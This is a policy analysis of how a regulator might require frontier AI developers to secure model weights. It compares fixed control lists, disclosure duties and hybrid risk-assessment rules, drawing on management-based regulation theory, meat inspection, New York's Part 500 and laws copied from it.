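A rule like the one applied to Hollin takes far more work to write, follow and check than a list of required controls or a duty to publish. It is probably still the best of the three designs for large frontier developers, but only if the regulator can recognize a poor risk assessment. A regulator that can't would do better to enforce a short list of controls and collect confidential reports. The table breaks this judgment down by test.

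| Test | Fixed mandate | Disclosure duty | Hybrid rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping pace with technology | Weak, because someone has to amend the list | Strong | Mixed: assessments can change at once, the list can't |
| Verifiability | Strong | Weak if the promises are vague | Strong for named controls, weaker for assessments |
| Fit to a few very different firms | Good only for controls that every developer needs | Strong | Strong |
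| Strength against state attackers | Weak, because experts disagree about what works | Weak, because there is no minimum | Uncertain; depends on dated plans and outside testing |
| Demands on the regulator's expertise | High when writing the list, low afterwards | Low | High throughout |
| Correcting harm to outsiders | Strong for the risks the list covers | Weak | Strong only if assessments must count that harm |

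### When firms should plan for themselves

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) explains when a regulator should require firms to do their own planning. The alternatives are to require particular actions, such as encrypting files, or to require a result. Requiring actions works when firms are alike and their technology is stable, because the same instruction fits all of them. Requiring a result works when the regulator can measure it easily. Requiring planning makes most sense when firms differ, results are hard to measure, and firms know more than the regulator about how to prevent the harm.

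Frontier developers only partly meet the first condition. One may own its data centers and design its own chips, while another rents both. But they all keep weights as large files on servers and need to know where the copies are. Their technology also changes quickly. In the theory, this has the same effect as differences between firms, because an instruction that fits this year's systems may not fit next year's.

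Frontier developers come closer to meeting the second condition, because nobody can directly measure how safe the weights are. But a regulator can measure some things, such as how much dummy data a test team gets out before anyone stops it.

The third condition is the most doubtful. A developer knows its own network better than any official does, but intelligence agencies probably know more about how foreign governments steal secrets. The usual argument for trusting the developer's judgment is therefore weakest for the most dangerous attackers. Moving that judgment to a state regulator wouldn't help much unless the regulator could get advice from people who know how those attackers work.

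Coglianese and Lazer say a regulator can apply their analysis separately to each part of a problem. For model weights, that leads to something like the hybrid, in which the law can name the controls every developer needs, require results where a test can measure them, and leave the rest to developers' own planning.

### Why a developer might plan badly on purpose

The same article models a firm's decision in two steps. Planning costs the firm Cp, and carrying out the plan brings a payoff M, which is negative if the work costs the firm more than it gains. The expected penalty is P1 for not planning and P2 for planning but not following through. Once the firm has a plan, it will carry it out only if M is greater than −P2, meaning that any loss from doing the work must be smaller than the expected penalty for skipping it.

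If M is positive, the regulator only has to make the firm look for improvements. Massachusetts requires companies that use large quantities of toxic chemicals to write plans for using less, but doesn't require them to carry out those plans. In one survey, about 80% of facilities said they had carried out at least some of the projects they identified. The same approach can work for some weight security. A developer that finds forgotten copies of its weights will probably delete them, because deletion takes little effort and protects its trade secrets.

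Defending against a foreign intelligence service is different. Suppose an honest assessment would cost a developer $2 million and show that it needs an isolated storage facility. The facility would cost $100 million and reduce the developer's own expected losses by $30 million, so M is −$70 million. Most of the benefit would go to other people. If the law makes the developer carry out its plan, the honest assessment would cost it a net $72 million, while a shallow assessment that omits the facility might cost $500,000.

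The expected penalty for a shallow assessment therefore has to exceed $71.5 million. If the regulator has a 50% chance of recognizing one, a fine of a little over $143 million is enough. If the chance is 1%, the fine has to exceed $7 billion, which no legislature is likely to allow. Good examiners would deter shallow assessments more than a higher maximum fine would.

Coglianese and Lazer warn that if a regulator requires firms to follow their plans but doesn't enforce the planning itself, firms may plan less or hide what they find. The RAISE Act runs this risk because it penalizes a developer for breaking its own framework but sets no minimum for the security planning behind it.

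If the law required the isolated facility, developers would no longer benefit from a shallow assessment. But lawmakers would first have to know that the facility was worth $100 million at every developer, including one that could get the same protection for less.

### Lessons from meat and fish inspection

Food safety is a useful test of this theory because American regulators switched to management-based rules in the 1990s. Food processors had to identify the points where contamination could happen, set a limit at each one and keep records. Coglianese and Lazer report that many processors did this badly. The Agriculture Department reviewed 47 meat and poultry plants in depth in 2000 and 2001 and found significant violations at 44. In 42 of those plants, the hazard analysis was incomplete.

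The department kept inspectors in every plant, but their traditional job was to look at and smell carcasses. They could check whether a plant followed its plan but not whether the plan was any good. Officials in the two largest inspection offices said they might need another five years to review all their plans.

Food still seems to have become safer. Salmonella fell by roughly 10% to 60%, depending on the type of meat, and the combined rate of seven bacterial illnesses fell by 23% between 1996 and 2001. These are comparisons over time, so other changes may explain part of the improvement, but the declines suggest that imperfect planning can be better than the old inspections alone.

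An AI regulator that relied on bank examiners could have the same trouble the meat inspectors had, but it would have far fewer plans to read. With 10 developers and 20 examiners, it could assign two people to each company full time. DFS would need more than 6,000 examiners to do that for the institutions it regulates.

Because the group is so small, regulators could also realistically approve plans in advance. Coglianese and Lazer note that Canada did this for fish processors, while the United States, whose inspection agency had fewer resources, checked plans later. Under the federal security standards for chemical plants, which lapsed in 2023, officials also approved each high-risk site's plan. For AI developers, the plan for defending against state attackers is the best candidate for advance approval, because it can involve decisions about buildings, and bad ones take years to undo. Developers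 should still be free to strengthen their defenses without waiting for approval.

### Leashes, principles and rules

Coglianese and Crum's *Leashes, not guardrails* (2025) makes the fullest case for regulating AI this way. They argue that AI tools have too many designs and uses for officials to specify in advance how each one should behave, so the law should instead require firms to look for risks, test their tools, document what they do and keep people in charge. They point to research linking similar rules to lower toxic air pollution and fewer foodborne illnesses.

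Coglianese and Crum's argument is stronger for the behavior of AI systems than for the theft of weights. A driving system and a hiring tool can cause very different harms and need different precautions, but a thief copies a weights file in much the same way whatever the model can do. Coglianese and Crum accept targeted rules where the right practice for a specific problem is clear, and a ban on keeping weights on laptops seems to qualify. They also warn that firms may just "go through the motions" unless someone audits them.

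*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes starting with broad principles under close supervision and adding specific rules as knowledge improves. The proposal assumes, among other things, that many safety practices are immature, that regulators have little expertise, and that regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules. The paper says more rules might be preferable from the start if those assumptions are wrong.

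Schuett and colleagues treat security as a partial exception and place it midway between principles and rules. Attacks specific to AI are still poorly understood, and good defenses depend on details that general requirements can miss. But experts had already written fairly prescriptive guidelines, probably because national security specialists knew so much about the subject. Schuett and colleagues therefore think regulators and standards bodies may be able to write effective security requirements with those specialists' help. They are much less confident about officials writing detailed policies on when a model becomes too dangerous.

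That supports naming the basic controls now. Since 2024, the draft SL5 standard has also given regulators more material on the highest level of security, but it is too new to put straight into law.

Part 500 has roughly followed the path that Schuett and colleagues recommend, since DFS waited until 2023 to make authentication and encryption nearly absolute duties. But that took DFS more than six years, and it had many reported break-ins to learn from. An AI law should probably set dates on which the regulator must decide which of the developers' practices are settled enough to require.

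### The case for a fixed list

DFS made the best argument for fixed requirements when it refused to let firms replace the named controls with their own risk-based choices. Named controls are easy to enforce, as DFS's settlements suggest, and firms know exactly what they have to do. Under a general duty of "reasonable" security, everyone may have to wait until after a breach for a court to explain what the duty requires.

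This is a good argument for protecting weights against criminals and dishonest employees, because experts largely agree on the basic controls.

The argument is weaker for defenses against government attackers. Experts don't agree on what would stop these attackers, who can also read the law and plan around it. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) criticizes risk-based AI regulation for assuming that rules can constrain a system without changing how it behaves. Fixed lists of defenses have the same problem, because if every developer must guard its network in the same way, an intelligence service has more reason to bribe a technician or tamper with a chip before delivery.

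The paper also objects that risk-based rules assume someone can list the risks in advance. This assumption is only partly true of weight theft. The main routes are familiar ones through networks, employees, suppliers and hardware, but a developer listing them a few years ago might well have left out its own AI agents. A yearly assessment gives the developer a chance to add them without waiting for the regulator to update a fixed list.

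### The case for disclosure

In July 2025, Anthropic proposed a transparency law for the largest developers and warned that rigid standards could go out of date within months. Disclosure lets outsiders compare companies' practices while nobody is sure which are best, and officials don't have to choose a security design they may not understand.

Collecting the information may itself improve security. Coglianese and Lazer regard a duty to disclose as a basic form of management-based regulation if its purpose is to make managers notice a problem. For example, an executive who has to describe how the company tracks its model weights may discover that nobody is tracking the old ones.

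This is a reasonable argument for most safety practices, but public disclosure works poorly for security. Developers have to leave out the details an expert would need to judge their security, and most of the people a stolen model might hurt can't respond to a weak policy by switching to another developer. Large corporate customers might switch, but they are likely to care more about their own data than about the model's weights.

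Confidential reports to the regulator solve the first problem. Schuett and colleagues think reporting requirements can already be quite specific, because it is fairly clear what governments need to know. Reports don't solve the second problem unless the regulator can act on them. If a developer truthfully reports that 600 people can copy its weights, a regulator with no minimum standard to enforce can only ask it to reconsider.

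### Where the comparison with finance breaks down

Part 500 depends on powers and knowledge that DFS already had. A bank needs a license and expects examiners to visit, so it has reason to take even a mildly worded letter seriously. A frontier developer must register with DIGIT, but DIGIT can't refuse to register it for poor security. Copying the text of Part 500 without DFS's powers would give the AI regulator much less influence than DFS has.

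DFS also receives filings from thousands of firms. If an insurer says stolen passwords are a remote risk, an examiner can compare that with what happened to similar insurers. There are few frontier developers, and few thefts of model weights are publicly known, either because they are rare or because companies hide or miss them. An examiner would therefore have little evidence for checking a developer's low estimate of the risk, which is another reason for the law to specify which attackers a developer must plan for.

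The attackers also differ. Ordinary controls could have prevented many of the break-ins that led to DFS penalties. Those controls are still necessary against a foreign intelligence service, which can use the same simple methods. But such a service can also spend years placing an employee or compromising a supplier, and nothing in the record of Part 500 shows that the rule would stop that.

A bank's own losses are also a somewhat better guide to the harm it could cause than an AI developer's are, because the bank's customers can complain, sue or leave. A hybrid rule for AI developers would have to clearly require them to count harm to outsiders in their assessments, which Part 500's wording may not do.

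### How the rule changed when others copied it

Other regulators have borrowed heavily from Part 500 at least twice. One version kept the yearly certification but made the named controls more flexible. The other kept the controls but did not require certification to the regulator.

The first is a 2017 model law from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which brings together the states' insurance regulators. A model law has no force until a state enacts it. According to JD Supra's *NAIC Insurance Data Security Model Law* (2017), the early drafts were quite different from New York's rule, but the last two adopted much of its terminology and structure. National Law Review reports that DFS superintendent Maria Vullo and her staff had worked closely with the drafters. The drafters copied New York's requirements for an incident response plan, supervision of suppliers, yearly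 certification and 72-hour notice. Vullo praised the model law for following New York's "risk assessment-based approach", according to Akin Gump's *National Association of Insurance Commissioners Issues Insurance Data Security Model Law*.

The NAIC model law lets insurers decide which of its listed security measures are appropriate for them. The list includes encryption and multi-factor authentication, so an insurer can use a self-serving assessment to avoid controls that New York would require. The drafters also cut and simplified the detailed requirements for suppliers, according to *NAIC Proposed Insurance Data Security Model Law Explained*. A comparison by CIAB (2017), a trade group for insurance brokers, shows that an insurer counts as meeting the model law's program requirements if it certifies that its security program complies with HIPAA.

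The drafters probably softened the text because they needed state legislatures to pass it and wanted insurers to face similar rules everywhere. In October 2017, the Treasury Department urged states to adopt the model and said Congress should act if they didn't have uniform rules within five years. Alston & Bird found that Michigan, Mississippi, South Carolina and Ohio had passed laws based on the model by 2019, and NAIC's *Government Affairs Brief Data Security Model Law* lists 23 jurisdictions in an undated count.

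Laws copied from another state can also fall behind the original. A drafting note reproduced in TALHI's *Data Security Model Law with Suggested Revisions* (2018) treats a firm that complies with New York's rule "effective March 1, 2017" as complying with the model law. When New York tightened its rule in 2023, the states that had enacted the model didn't automatically get the stricter version. States that copy one another's AI laws will have the same problem, and a list of AI security requirements would probably become outdated faster.

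The second copy is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC)'s *Standards for Safeguarding Customer Information* (2021), known as the Safeguards Rule. It covers financial companies outside banking, such as payday lenders and mortgage brokers. The 2019 proposal drew heavily on New York's rule and the insurance model, according to Mayer Brown (2021). Sullivan & Cromwell's *FTC Publishes Final Safeguards Rule* notes that the final version kept many of New York's substantive requirements. The FTC required encryption and multi-factor authentication but allowed substitutes if the firm's head of security approved them in writing. The authentication requirement covered "any individual accessing any information system", and New York adopted almost the same words two years later.

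The FTC approved the changes 3–2, according to JD Supra's *FTC Sharpens Its Cyber Enforcement Tool* (2021). The two dissenters thought the detailed requirements gave up too much of the old rule's flexibility. That concern is reasonable for a small lender, but the written substitutes preserve much of that flexibility.

The head of security must report to the firm's board every year, but nobody has to certify compliance to the FTC. This is probably because the FTC brings cases against companies that break the law and doesn't examine lenders on a schedule, so it would have few people to read thousands of certifications.

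The FTC's rules for small firms also differ from New York's. Firms with data on fewer than 5,000 consumers don't need a written risk assessment, an incident response plan or yearly reports to the board, according to Orrick, but they still need encryption and multi-factor authentication. New York does nearly the opposite, excusing small firms from encryption while requiring every firm to assess its risks. The FTC's choice makes more sense for a regulator that won't read the assessments. The FTC's threshold is also closer to what a drafter needs for AI, because it depends on how much a thief could take rather than how many people the company employs.

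### Whether the hybrid combines the faults of both parents

A hybrid rule could have both an outdated list of controls and an assessment written to suit the developer's budget. Suppose attackers learn to read weights from a chip's memory by corrupting its built-in software. The rule's list, written two years earlier, doesn't cover this attack. The developer rates it as unlikely because fixing the problem would mean replacing $500 million of hardware. A thief can still take the weights even though the developer has every named control, a complete assessment and two honest signatures.

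A fixed list would have missed the same attack, and so might a published framework. The hybrid usually has an advantage because a risk goes unaddressed only if both the list and the assessment fail. Suppose the list misses 30% of serious attack routes and the assessment misses 40%. If the misses were unrelated, only 12% of routes would escape both. They will overlap more than that, because the newest and most expensive problems are hard for both to handle. In the worst case, the assessment catches nothing that the list missed, and the hybrid misses the same 30% as the list.

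The hybrid can do harm that the list alone would not. A signed certification may persuade officials that the weights are safer than they are. Examiners may also spend their time on the list, where violations are easy to prove, and review the assessment only briefly. The developer would then pay for a large planning exercise that improves nothing. Coglianese and Lazer similarly note that vague planning duties are hard to enforce, but very specific ones destroy the flexibility that justified them.

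An outside team that tries to steal the weights is the best protection against this, because it doesn't have to accept the list or the developer's opinion. The team might be unable to imitate a foreign intelligence service, but it could find expensive problems that the developer preferred to rate as unlikely.

A legislature that doubts its regulator can hire the right people could phase in the hybrid, starting with the named controls, confidential reports and outside tests. Developers would write assessments from the start, but the regulator would begin approving them only when it had enough qualified staff to reject a bad one.
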